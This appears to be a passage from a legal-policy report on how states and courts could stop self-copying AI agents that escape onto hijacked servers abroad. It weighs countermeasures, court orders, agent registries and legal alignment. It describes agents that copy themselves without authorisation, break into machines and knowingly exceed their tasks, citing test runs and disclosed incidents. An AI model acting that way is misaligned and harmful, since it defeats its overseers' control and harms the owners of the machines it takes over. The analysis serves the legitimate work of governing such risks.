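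The duty might also bind the state where an agent's developer is based. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory, whether the harm comes from misuse or malfunction. It concedes that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, and that agents may act unpredictably.

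The argument is strongest when the model runs in the developer's home country. If an agent in Finland sends every request to a data centre in California, the attack uses American territory, and the United States could order the developer to cut the agent off. If a copy has its own weights, such an order would not stop it. Australia would then have to argue that the United States should have prevented the escape, citing, for example, the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The EU's version of the duty gives that claim little support because it includes no general obligation to monitor in advance.

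### Necessity

Unlike countermeasures, a plea of necessity requires no earlier wrong by the other state. In 1967 the Liberian-flagged tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled oil. British aircraft bombed the wreck outside British waters to burn the remaining oil. Liberia had done nothing wrong, and no government protested. A self-copying agent that no state controls is a rather similar hazard, though it would be on another state's territory rather than on the high seas.

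A state can rely on necessity only if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and a state that contributed to the danger can't rely on necessity. Under the EU declaration, the type of infrastructure at risk can make an interest essential if the state as a whole depends on that infrastructure. An attack on a power grid might qualify, but an attack on one clinic probably would not. A state that has not yet contacted the other government can hardly claim that disabling the copy was the only way to protect its interest.

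### What Australia could do within hours

Suppose Australia wants the Finnish and Indian copies stopped the same day. Its safest options come first.

1. **Act at home.** The clinic can disconnect its computers, and Australian authorities can have internet providers block traffic from the two foreign servers where Australian law allows. This is an exercise of power on Australian territory, so Finland and India have no ground to object. The copies keep running, but they would have to find another route to Australia.
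2. **Contact the owners.** Australia can send both companies the evidence and ask them to isolate their machines and save the logs. Each has every reason to agree.
3. **Ask the governments.** Finland can use police powers on its own territory, and Australia can reach it through the cybercrime treaty's 24-hour contact points. India has not joined that treaty, but states have also set up a UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents.
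4. **Ask for consent to act remotely.** This is useful if Australian experts have a way to stop the agent that local police lack. Finland might agree within hours. India might too, but its stress on sovereignty suggests that Australia should not assume so.
5. **Take countermeasures.** Australia would first need to show that Finland or India had breached a duty to it. A few hours' delay is unlikely to be a breach.
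6. **Plead necessity.** One clinic's loss is not enough. The plea would become plausible if the Finnish copy were shutting down hospitals across Australia and nobody in Finland could be reached.

The case against India is the weaker of the two, because the Indian copy has not yet attacked anything in Australia. Australia has good reason to fear an attack, but it can't easily accuse India of tolerating one that hasn't happened. Finland would also have little room to take countermeasures on Australia's behalf. Delerue counts only six countries that clearly support some form of countermeasures by a state that was not injured, and Finland is not one of them.

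If Australian police delete the Indian copy anyway, India could demand an apology and a promise not to do it again. It could also prosecute the officers under its own hacking law, as Russia tried to do with an FBI agent. Judging by past cases, it would quite possibly do neither, especially if the company were glad to have its server back. Australia would then have to consider how it would respond if Indian police deleted a program from a server in Sydney.

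## What can a court order when the copies, or the people behind them, are out of reach?

Australian judges, like Australian police, have no right to switch off a server in India, but they can order a company within their power to act abroad through its own staff. If the company disobeys, the court can fine it and take the money from its Australian accounts without a foreign court's help. Most of the case law comes from disputes over search results and social media posts, where a company could remove material worldwide but was willing to do so only in some countries.

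### When courts give worldwide orders

Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its goods to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to remove all of Datalink's websites from its search results in every country.

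In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order that Google remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. The majority held that a court with power over a person can direct that person's conduct anywhere in the world if a narrower order would not work. An order limited to Canada would not have worked because most of Datalink's sales were elsewhere. Google had done nothing wrong, but Datalink could not run a viable business without appearing in its results. The majority added that Google had to act only where it controlled its search engine, which resembles the control rule for data stored abroad. The two dissenting judges objected that the supposedly temporary order was in effect permanent. They also thought Datalink broke the ban on selling online as soon as it put up a website, whether or not Google listed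 it.

Google then asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to block the order in the United States. Judge Edward Davila did so in *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017) under Section 230, a statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. Equustek filed no opposition, and he did not rule on Google's arguments about free speech and comity. Proskauer's *California Court Enjoins Canadian Court's Global De-Listing Order to Google* (2017) described a potential conflict between the two courts. In 2018, however, a British Columbia judge kept the order in place. American law allowed Google to list Datalink's sites but did not require it to, so Google could obey both courts. A favourable ruling at home therefore gives a company little protection in a foreign country where it has business to lose.

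France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google 100,000 euros in 2016 for removing certain links about individuals only from the European versions of its search engine. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not require worldwide removal, since many countries either don't recognise a right to have such links removed or balance privacy against access to information differently. EU law does not forbid worldwide removal either, so a national court or regulator may order it after weighing those interests.

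The CJEU (2019) ruled on a Facebook post that insulted the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, which Facebook had blocked only in Austria. The Court held that a national judge may order a host to remove such a post worldwide, within the limits of international law, along with identical posts by anyone else. The order may also cover posts that convey the same message in slightly different words, provided the host can find them with automated tools, without judging each one itself. A judge may not make a host monitor everything it stores. Austria's Supreme Court later required worldwide deletion, according to CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court confirms worldwide removal of defamatory comments on Facebook*.

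An Australian judge was less willing to order posts hidden worldwide. In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, told X to remove 65 posts with a video of the attack. X blocked them for users in Australia, but the Commissioner wanted them hidden everywhere because Australians can get around such a block with software that disguises their location. Days before the ruling, Svantesson (2024), in *Global content orders*, described Australia's record on the geographical reach of such orders as mixed.

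In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide a video worldwide. The statute required only "reasonable steps", and he did not think it let one country's official decide what people everywhere could see. Experts on American law agreed that a US court would not enforce the order, and Kennett was reluctant to make one that nobody could enforce. People could also still find the video on other platforms.

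In each of these cases the court had power over the company, and the company could comply. The outcomes differed largely because some orders would interfere more than others with other countries' choices. The Canadian judges assumed that most countries protect intellectual property, while the video before Kennett was lawful in the United States. A self-copying agent should be closer to the Canadian case, because hacking is a crime in most countries and it is hard to think of a government that would want to protect a program running on a stolen server.

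### Could a court order a cloud company to delete every copy?

Suppose copies of an agent are running on machines that one large cloud company rents out in ten countries. A Canadian court could probably order the company to delete them all, because the company does business in Canada, its staff can close the accounts from anywhere, and an order limited to Canadian data centres would let the agent return from abroad.

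The difficulty is defining a copy. A provider can recognise an exact copy of the weights by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. But if the agent uses a public model, thousands of lawful customers may have the same file, and an order to delete every match would shut down their work too. The court would need to describe the agent more narrowly, for example by its weights together with the operator's instructions and the accounts or addresses it has used.

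The CJEU's Facebook ruling supports an order to delete identical material no matter who stored it. It gives less support once the copies have diverged or an operator has retrained the weights, because a provider would then have to decide for itself whether an altered program was still the same agent. The CJEU said a court may not require a provider to make that kind of judgment. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced the rules the Court applied, but it keeps the ban on general monitoring.

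Searching for the copies is also difficult. Scanning every customer's storage for one fingerprint a judge has specified might be acceptable in Europe, although it comes close to general monitoring. The scan would miss weights that a customer had encrypted with a key the provider doesn't hold.

An American provider might try Google's defence. Davila reasoned that ordering a service to remove someone else's content treats the service as a publisher. A public library of models could make a serious argument on that basis if a foreign court ordered it to take down weights. The argument is much weaker for a company renting out a machine that a program is using to attack a clinic, because the complaint is about what the program does, not what anyone published. No court has decided either case.

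A worldwide order to delete unauthorised copies achieves nothing if the operator can't reach them. A judge could instead order the operator to disclose the agent's instructions and passwords, and to stop launching agents with the same set-up.

### Enforcing a judgment in another country

If a defendant's money is in another country, the winner has to get the judgment recognised there, which means that the local authorities treat it as binding. They can then enforce it, for example by taking money from the defendant's bank account.

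Inside the EU, enforcing a judgment across borders is nearly automatic under the Brussels I Recast Regulation. If the clinic wins against the operator in Germany, it can take the judgment and a standard certificate to the enforcement authorities in Finland without a Finnish court's approval, even though the clinic is Australian. The Finnish court can refuse enforcement only on limited grounds, such as a conflict with basic public policy or a defendant who didn't receive the claim in time to respond. It can't reconsider whether the German judge was right.

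Orders to do something can also take effect across the EU, with some restrictions. If a German court threatens a daily fine for disobedience, the winner can collect the fine in Finland only after the German court has set the final amount. A temporary order that a judge made without hearing the defendant can be enforced in other EU countries only after the defendant has received it.

The Hague Conference on Private International Law has tried to create a wider system with its *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019). Member states must enforce each other's civil judgments if the case had one of several listed links to the country that decided it. The link for wrongs outside contracts covers only death, physical injury, and damage to or loss of tangible property, and the act that directly caused the harm must have happened in the country whose court gave the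 judgment. The clinic lost data and income, and the attack came from Finland, so an Australian judgment would meet neither condition.

The Convention does not cover privacy, defamation or intellectual property, and temporary orders don't count as judgments. It also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages. The restriction to physical harm matters less if the claimant sues in the defendant's home country, because the defendant's residence there is a sufficient link by itself. If the operator kept its money in London, for example, the clinic could use the Convention to enforce a German judgment there.

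HCCH (2026) counted 33 members bound by the Convention in June 2026. They are the EU and all its member states except Denmark, plus Ukraine, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified (Dutch Treaty Database, *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*). Australia, Canada and India are not parties.

Enforcing an Australian judgment against the developer in California would depend on that state's law. State law governs the enforcement of foreign money judgments in the United States, as Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, explains. A Californian court must recognise a final foreign money judgment unless an objection listed in the state's statute applies, and it does not retry the case.

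The developer's best objection would be that the Australian court had no power over it. The Californian court would generally apply American standards, under which a loss in Australia would not be enough by itself to establish that power. The judgment should be enforceable if the developer sells its model in Australia and the claim relates to that business, or if the developer defended the case there on its merits. If the developer had no business in Australia and ignored the suit, the clinic would probably have to bring a new suit in California.

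The clinic might find it easier to enforce an Australian judgment in Germany than in Finland. A German court would probably recognise the judgment against the operator, since German rules also let victims sue where the damage occurred. Finland generally enforces foreign judgments only under a treaty or statute, so the clinic would have to sue the Finnish company again in Finland.

English, Australian and Canadian courts can freeze a defendant's assets worldwide to stop it from moving its money before the case ends, and banks that know of the order have to comply. The US Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999) that American federal courts can't do this in an ordinary claim for damages.

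### When no operator can be found

The clinic may be able to obtain the operator's name. Courts in several countries can order a company to identify a wrongdoer who used its services, even if the company did nothing wrong. The Supreme Court of Canada compared the order against Google to these *Norwich* orders, which victims of anonymous fraud use against internet providers. The clinic could seek one against a cloud provider or payment company that had dealt with the operator. If the operator gave a false name and paid with a stolen card, the company's records might show little more than an internet address.

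Lawyers have more experience with software designed to have nobody in charge. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members control software on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain) by voting with digital tokens. Ooki DAO ran a service for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, without the registration that American law requires. The founders originally ran the service through a company. When they handed it to the DAO in 2021, one of them said they would no longer be able to do anything if regulators asked them to comply.

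In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading, sued the DAO itself in San Francisco. The DAO had no address, so the CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and announced the suit in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this because members were clearly discussing the notice, but he also wanted the CFTC to serve a known token holder, and it served the two founders. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick ruled against it by default in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, treating it as an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued under its common name. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down.

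The Ooki case would help the clinic mainly if the unknown operator turned out to be a group that ran the agent together. The court papers sent through a chat box in that case reached people who could have hired a lawyer, whereas a message to a copy on a hijacked server might reach only the agent. The Ooki order also could not remove the trading software from the blockchain.

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned Tornado Cash software that nobody could change. Tornado Cash mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that others can't trace it, and North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 under a law that lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, and six users sued.

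The federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for the users because it found that Tornado Cash's core programs were not property. It reasoned that property is something a person can own and stop others from using. The developers had permanently given up the ability to change the programs, so nobody could stop anyone from using them. The judges left it to Congress to update the law, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

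Published weights are like those programs in that their developer can't take them back, but whoever controls a server can stop a copy running on it. *Van Loon* might therefore make it harder to sanction an open model itself, but it would not prevent the police from seizing a machine that runs one. The ruling interprets a single American sanctions law and binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

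### Actions against a thing

A court can sometimes proceed against a thing instead of a person, which lawyers call an action *in rem*. The judgment affects only the thing and people's rights in it. The owner may be unknown or abroad, but the thing normally has to be within the court's territory.

Ships are the traditional example. In the *Malek Adhel* case (1844), the captain of an American ship attacked other vessels without his employers' knowledge. The US Supreme Court upheld the ship's seizure even though its owners were innocent, treating the vessel itself as the offender. An agent that breaks into computers without its operator's knowledge is quite similar. But the court could order the ship forfeited only because the navy had captured it and brought it to an American port.

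The same principle applies to internet domain names. A 1999 American law allows a trade mark owner to sue a domain name where its registry is located if the owner can't find the person who registered it or bring that person before an American court. The London department store Harrods used this law in Virginia against names that a company in Buenos Aires had registered.

Model weights are harder to treat this way. A Texas court could deal with the file on a server in Texas, but its judgment would not affect identical files in Finland and India. It is also uncertain whether a data file counts as property for every purpose. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a company could not keep a customer's database as security for an unpaid bill, because that remedy applies only to physical things. Seizing the server would avoid the question of whether data is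 property, but the server belongs to a victim, and most American forfeiture laws now protect innocent owners, unlike the law in 1844.

A crypto wallet is a more promising target because the clinic could be paid from it. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), the English High Court treated bitcoin as property and helped an insurer pursue a ransom it had paid to unidentified hackers. It can be difficult to decide where a coin is located. English judges have placed it where its owner lives, which doesn't help if the only known holder is an agent.

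Control of the wallet may matter more than its location, because anyone who has the private key, a secret number, can move the coins. In 2021 the FBI used a key it had obtained to recover 63.7 bitcoins of the ransom that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid. An agent that spends money without help needs access to a key, probably on the machine where it runs. Finnish police who copied the server's disk might find the key, although another copy of the agent with the same key could empty the wallet first. A court could also order the agent to pay, which would make no sense with an ordinary virus, but it would have no way to punish a refusal.

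### What courts can still do

If the operator is unknown, a court has to act through whoever supplies something the agent needs or controls the machine it runs on.

| Who receives the order | What a court can order | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | close accounts, delete copies and identify the customer | the copy runs on a machine outside its control |
| Crypto exchange, or a company that issues tokens it can freeze | freeze funds and identify the account holder | only the agent has the key, and nobody can freeze the currency |
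| Domain registry | switch off a name or transfer it | the agent does not use a domain name |
| Owner of the machine, or local police | isolate or seize the machine and preserve the evidence | the machine is in another country |

In the four-country example, the copies run on hijacked machines, so orders to cloud providers and payment companies would probably achieve little. The remaining options are the owners of the machines and the local police. None of this would compensate the clinic unless the police found a wallet with money in it.

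## What new rules have been proposed?

Existing law can do little about a copy on a hijacked server when nobody can find the operator. The proposals for new rules differ mainly in their connecting factor, the fact that ties an agent to a country. The table shows how five possible connecting factors apply to the four-country example, in which the agent copied itself without being asked.

| Connecting factor | Who would hold authority | If nobody can find the operator |
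|---|---|---|
| home of the operator or developer | Germany or the United States | the United States, through the developer |
| place of harm | Australia for the clinic's loss; each host's country for that host's loss | the same, but without the main defendant |
| place of the machine | the United States, Canada, Finland and India, for one copy each | the same |
| registration | Germany, if the operator registered the agent there | nobody, if the agent was never on a register |
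| rules built into the agent | no state; whoever sets up the agent chooses the law it follows | the same, unless the operator removed the rules |

### Home, harm or machine

The simplest rule would give authority to the home state of whoever is behind the agent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) includes the locations of the developer, operator and user among the options for deciding which law an agent should follow. Similarly, *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026), from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), mentions the location of the core developers as a possible connecting factor for decentralised autonomous organisations like Ooki DAO.

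In the four-country example, a home-state rule would let German courts apply German law to all the victims' claims against the operator. The operator's money and records are also in Germany. But Australia, which suffered the largest loss, would have no say in how careful German operators have to be, and an operator could move to a country that requires less care. German police would still need Finland's consent to act on the copy in Finland.

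If nobody can find the operator, only the developer's home is left. For a retrained open-weight model, a court would first have to decide whether the developer is the original company or the person who retrained it. For DAOs, HCCH also mentions a choice-of-law clause written into the code and the country most closely connected with the organisation's activities. The clause could not bind the clinic, which never agreed to it. Lawyers could argue that the agent's activities are most closely connected with Germany, California, Finland or Australia.

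Under Rome II, the place of harm already decides which law applies, and the European Parliament's 2020 draft also relied on the place of harm. This approach suits the clinic, which could claim under Australian law regardless of who operated the agent. Its weakness is that when an agent does damage in many countries, many countries' laws apply.

HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024) describes a partial remedy that the expert Pietro Ortolani proposed to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in 2023. He was discussing virtual worlds, where users anywhere can harm each other. He thought these would make the EU's "mosaic" rule untenable, because under that rule victims claim part of their loss in each country where they suffered harm. He suggested that the EU write the centre-of-interests test into its legislation, so that victims could sue where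 their lives are centred.

A similar test for companies would let a hospital chain with damaged servers in ten member states bring one suit instead of ten. It would change nothing for the clinic, whose whole loss is in Australia, and the other victims would still have their own courts. A place-of-harm rule also gives Australia no power over the Finnish server, even after the attack.

Kolt and colleagues also list the place where the agent runs. Police already follow this rule, and it works even without an operator, since Finnish officers can seize a Finnish server no matter who launched the agent. It would be a poor rule for compensation. Finnish courts would decide the clinic's claim against a German operator merely because the agent found a suitable graphics card in Finland. In the Palisade run, four countries would have gained authority in under three hours. If an agent split its model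 across television boxes in several countries, each government would have authority only over a fragment that is useless by itself.

### How ships get a nationality

Ships move between countries too, and international law deals with this by giving each ship a nationality. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), every state sets its own conditions for flying its flag. On the high seas, which belong to no state, a ship is normally subject only to its flag state's jurisdiction. The flag state has to keep a register, check that its ships are safe and investigate serious accidents.

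The system has reversed the result of the Lotus case. Under the Convention, a ship's officer can now face trial over a collision on the high seas only in the flag state or the officer's home state.

If agents had flags, the German operator would register its agent in Germany, and Germany would have to supervise it wherever it ran. But shipowners have long chosen flags for low taxes and light regulation. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40% of the world's shipping capacity, although most of the owners are based elsewhere. Critics call these registries flags of convenience. The Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in the *Saiga* case (1999) that a weak link doesn't entitle other states to reject a ship's registration. Operators of agents would probably also look for low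 taxes and light regulation, and setting up a company abroad is easier than moving a shipping business.

A ship without a nationality has no flag state to protect it. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is stateless. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner can claim compensation. American courts go further and let the government prosecute the crews of stateless ships for drug smuggling even if the voyage had no other link to the United States. Some lawyers think a state needs such a link to prosecute.

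Any state may board a stateless ship on the high seas because no state's territory is involved there. That reasoning rarely extends to disabling an unregistered agent, because the server it runs on is nearly always in some country. The copy in India is more like a stateless ship tied up in Mumbai harbour, which India can already board but Australia could board only with India's permission.

Shipping law also offers a way to give that permission in advance. Under agreements the United States made with Liberia and Panama in 2004, it can ask to board a ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction and treat the flag state's silence as consent after two hours. States could make a similar agreement about unauthorised copies of agents. For example, if Finland did not answer an Australian request within two hours, Australian police could isolate the server remotely. They would have to pay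 for the damage if they picked the wrong machine.

Such a treaty would suit the speed of the Palisade agents much better than mutual legal assistance does, and it would also work when the operator is unknown. Nobody appears to have proposed one for agents, though, and a government that stresses its sovereignty, as India does, might refuse to let its silence count as consent.

### Identifiers and registers for agents

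To register agents, authorities need a way to tell them apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration number. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact to shut it down. If the copy in Finland had kept such an identifier, the police would not have to trace the agent through logs in Texas and Canada.

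Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a more ambitious design. It would work in four steps:

1. A person or company registers an agent in the country where that person or company is domiciled. Blycha and colleagues call this the agent's home registry.
2. The entry links the agent to the person who answers for it and to machine-readable rules on what it may do.
3. Software attached to the agent checks each act against the rules and blocks those that they do not allow.
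4. Other companies' systems refuse to deal with an agent that can't prove it has a valid registration.

Copying would be one of the acts that need permission. The operator's rules would state how many copies the agent may make and on which machines. Each copy would get its own entry beneath its parent's and could never have more powers than the parent. If the operator cancelled the parent's authority, every copy beneath it would lose its authority too.

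Under this proposal, the agent in the four-country example would belong to a German register, and someone there could withdraw the authority of copies in other countries without accessing a foreign server. The clinic would have more difficulty identifying the operator, because the public entry would not name it. The registrar would hold the name and disclose it under the law of its own country, so an Australian victim would depend on German disclosure rules.

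The design also leaves some conflicts between countries unresolved. If two companies keep their agents' records in different countries, they have to agree on whose system will settle a disagreement between the agents. Blycha and colleagues compare this with negotiating which country's law or courts will govern a contract.

They accept that a copy made outside the register escapes it, such as an open-weight model on hardware that no participant controls. Banks, airlines and other participants could refuse to deal with the copy, but this matters only if the copy needs something from them. A copy on a hijacked machine may need nothing. Arbel and colleagues' proposal for AI-run companies has the same weakness. Special chips could hold a device's registration and switch the device off when someone cancels the registration. Even these chips would not stop an agent from using the device's processor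 to run a model, and existing television boxes don't have them.

If the operator is unknown, registration doesn't give the clinic anyone to sue, because an operator who hides behind a false name has no reason to register. A registration law might still help cloud providers block agents. A provider now needs evidence that a program is doing harm, but under such a law it could refuse any unregistered agent.

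One rival proposal could also help victims get paid. Blycha and colleagues describe a plan by Kevin Werbach, an American scholar, with three levels of registration. At the highest level, the operator posts a bond, a sum set aside in case something goes wrong. If the bond were held in Germany, the clinic would not have to search for the operator's assets. The EU already has a register, but it covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, and probably leaves out most agents.

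There is little evidence so far for Blycha and colleagues' design. They have begun simulations to measure how much harm it prevents, but have not published the results. A company called Nooriam develops the protocols the system would run on, so it has a commercial interest in governments requiring registration.

### Agents that follow the law

Developers could instead try to build agents that refuse to break the law, which Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment. In one version, an agent would follow the rules that would bind a human in its position, even though those rules don't legally bind the agent. For example, an agent selling a product would not make fraudulent claims about it. Kolt and colleagues see this as a minimum standard that would supplement regulation of the companies.

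An agent that works across borders has to identify which country's law to follow. Kolt and colleagues consider basing this on the location of the companies, the user, the servers or the people its actions affect. They leave open who should choose among these options, but mention legislators, courts, developers and users as possibilities. The agent could then consult location data, contracts and a regularly updated database of national laws. Developers would have to test whether it reliably identifies the right country.

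The choice hardly matters for the break-ins in the four-country example, because hacking is a crime in all six countries. An agent that followed any one of their laws would have stopped before it entered the first server. The choice matters when the laws conflict, such as when a German operator asks its agent to copy payment records from India to Germany. India's central bank requires payment companies to keep such data in India, and German law has no such rule.

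If the law depended on the server's location, an agent could change which law applies to it by copying itself to another country. If the developer chose the law, a company in California would decide which country's rules govern agents all over the world. That would weaken one of Kolt and colleagues' main arguments, that law deserves more weight than company policies because public institutions make it.

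Svantesson, in *A Vision for the Future of Private International Law and the Internet*, suggests a way to choose between laws. He imagines software that finds every national rule that applies to an activity and reconciles those that clash. If a Canadian with friends in 100 countries posts something on a social network, for example, the laws of a vast number of countries may apply. For each rule, the software would ask three questions:

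- Is there a substantial connection between the matter and the state?
- Does the state have a legitimate interest in applying this rule?
- Is it reasonable to apply the rule, given the other interests at stake?

The test applies to one rule at a time, so Australia could pass it for a rule on compensating the clinic but fail it for a rule on how the German operator runs its board. This is more precise than asking whether "Australian law" applies. But Finland, Germany and Australia would all have a connection to the break-in and a legitimate interest in punishing it, so the outcome would depend on the third question. Svantesson leaves the ranking of conflicting rules to "agreed criteria", which states would still have to negotiate.

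Legal alignment could prevent some unauthorised copying, and it is the only one of these proposals that would do so from inside the model. But it is not yet reliable, because many agents in the Hugging Face attack knowingly went beyond their task. An unknown operator could also retrain an open-weight model to ignore the law. Legal alignment also gives no state the authority to switch off a copy that is already running on somebody else's server.

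### The Hague Conference

HCCH is the body most likely to write a worldwide rule on courts and applicable law for AI, but it has not started to. Its 2024 report came closest to discussing autonomous agents in a passage on avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual worlds. If an avatar can act on its own, HCCH thought lawyers would need to know whether it is an agent or the user's device, who controls it and whether it has legal personality. HCCH added that the user might be liable for any harm the avatar causes.

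The January 2026 report does not propose a rule on jurisdiction or on shutting down agents. It covers subjects from digital platforms to DAOs, and its short section on AI is mainly about contracts that automated systems make. It leaves several questions open, such as how to locate the parties when they have not chosen a court or a law, and whether existing conventions apply to disputes about AI. HCCH staff also give priority to other digital subjects, including central bank digital currencies.

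In March 2026, HCCH's member states told its staff to keep monitoring AI, subject to available resources. Under HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026), any work beyond monitoring, such as a legal framework, would need a new decision, which the states could make at their March 2027 meeting. None of the papers listed so far for that meeting on HCCH's *Council on General Affairs and Policy* page concerns AI.

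A separate HCCH project, a draft convention on parallel proceedings, could help with the four-country example sooner. Parallel proceedings are lawsuits about the same dispute in more than one country. For instance, the clinic might sue the operator in Australia while the operator asks a German court to declare that it owes nothing. In 2027 the member states will decide whether to continue work on the draft, and if they do, the next negotiating session will be in October or November of that year. Progress is usually slow, and HCCH's last round of work on the judgments convention took seven years, from 2012 to 2019.

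Another organisation, the Rome-based institute UNIDROIT, works to make countries' private law more alike. In 2025 its governing council recommended a project on using civil liability law to regulate digital risks, with medium priority for the first stage (UNIDROIT (2025)). If countries adopted similar liability rules, it would matter less which country's law governed the clinic's claim, but the project would not decide which court hears the claim.

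### The diplomatic initiatives of November 2026

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the broadest call for new rules at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked states to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

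The next day the UN chief told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common ways to check their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted to hold AI companies accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are. He didn't say which country should do this when an agent causes harm in several. The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

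Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States and China did not sign.

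Britain wants the G20, the group of large economies that it will lead in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 would be a useful place to negotiate help with shutdowns because all six countries in the example belong to it, with Finland represented through the EU.

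As their sponsors have described them, none of these plans contains a rule on jurisdiction or a duty to help another country shut down an agent. The promise to share alerts comes closest, since a developer that noticed an escape could warn Finland before the clinic lost anything. Finland would then have the information it needs but no new obligation to act on it.

The United States, where the leading developers are based, has so far preferred voluntary commitments. The Brussels Times reports in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) that President Trump and several AI executives reached an agreement in September 2026 that relies mainly on self-regulation.

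### The case for leaving the law alone

Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, argued in 1996 that a special law of cyberspace made as little sense as a "law of the horse". People buy horses, race them and get kicked by them, and courts handle all of this with the general law of contract, property and negligence. He also doubted that lawmakers understood new technology well enough to write good rules for it.

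Much of that argument applies to self-copying agents. If the operator is known, the clinic can already sue in Germany, and existing rules make clear which law the court will apply. Police have disabled botnets in dozens of countries without a botnet treaty. Lawmakers would also be guessing about the facts, since no agent is known to have copied itself abroad outside a test. A special rule can also be worse than existing law, as critics said of the European Parliament's 2020 draft when compared with Rome II.

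The argument for relying on existing law is weaker when nobody can find the agent's operator. Negligence law doesn't help a clinic with no one to sue, and it doesn't make the Indian police answer faster. Some newer rules have the same gap. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) examined five AI governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act, and found provisions that assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human in charge. Waiting would also make registration harder to establish, because every agent launched without registering adds to the number outside the system.

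States could accept most of Easterbrook's argument and still fill the largest gap by agreeing on how quickly a government must answer a request to isolate a machine, and what happens if it doesn't. They could leave the rules on courts and applicable law as they are, and would not have to settle what an agent is or whose law it should follow. The agreement could also cover ordinary botnets, so it would be useful even if agents never spread this way.
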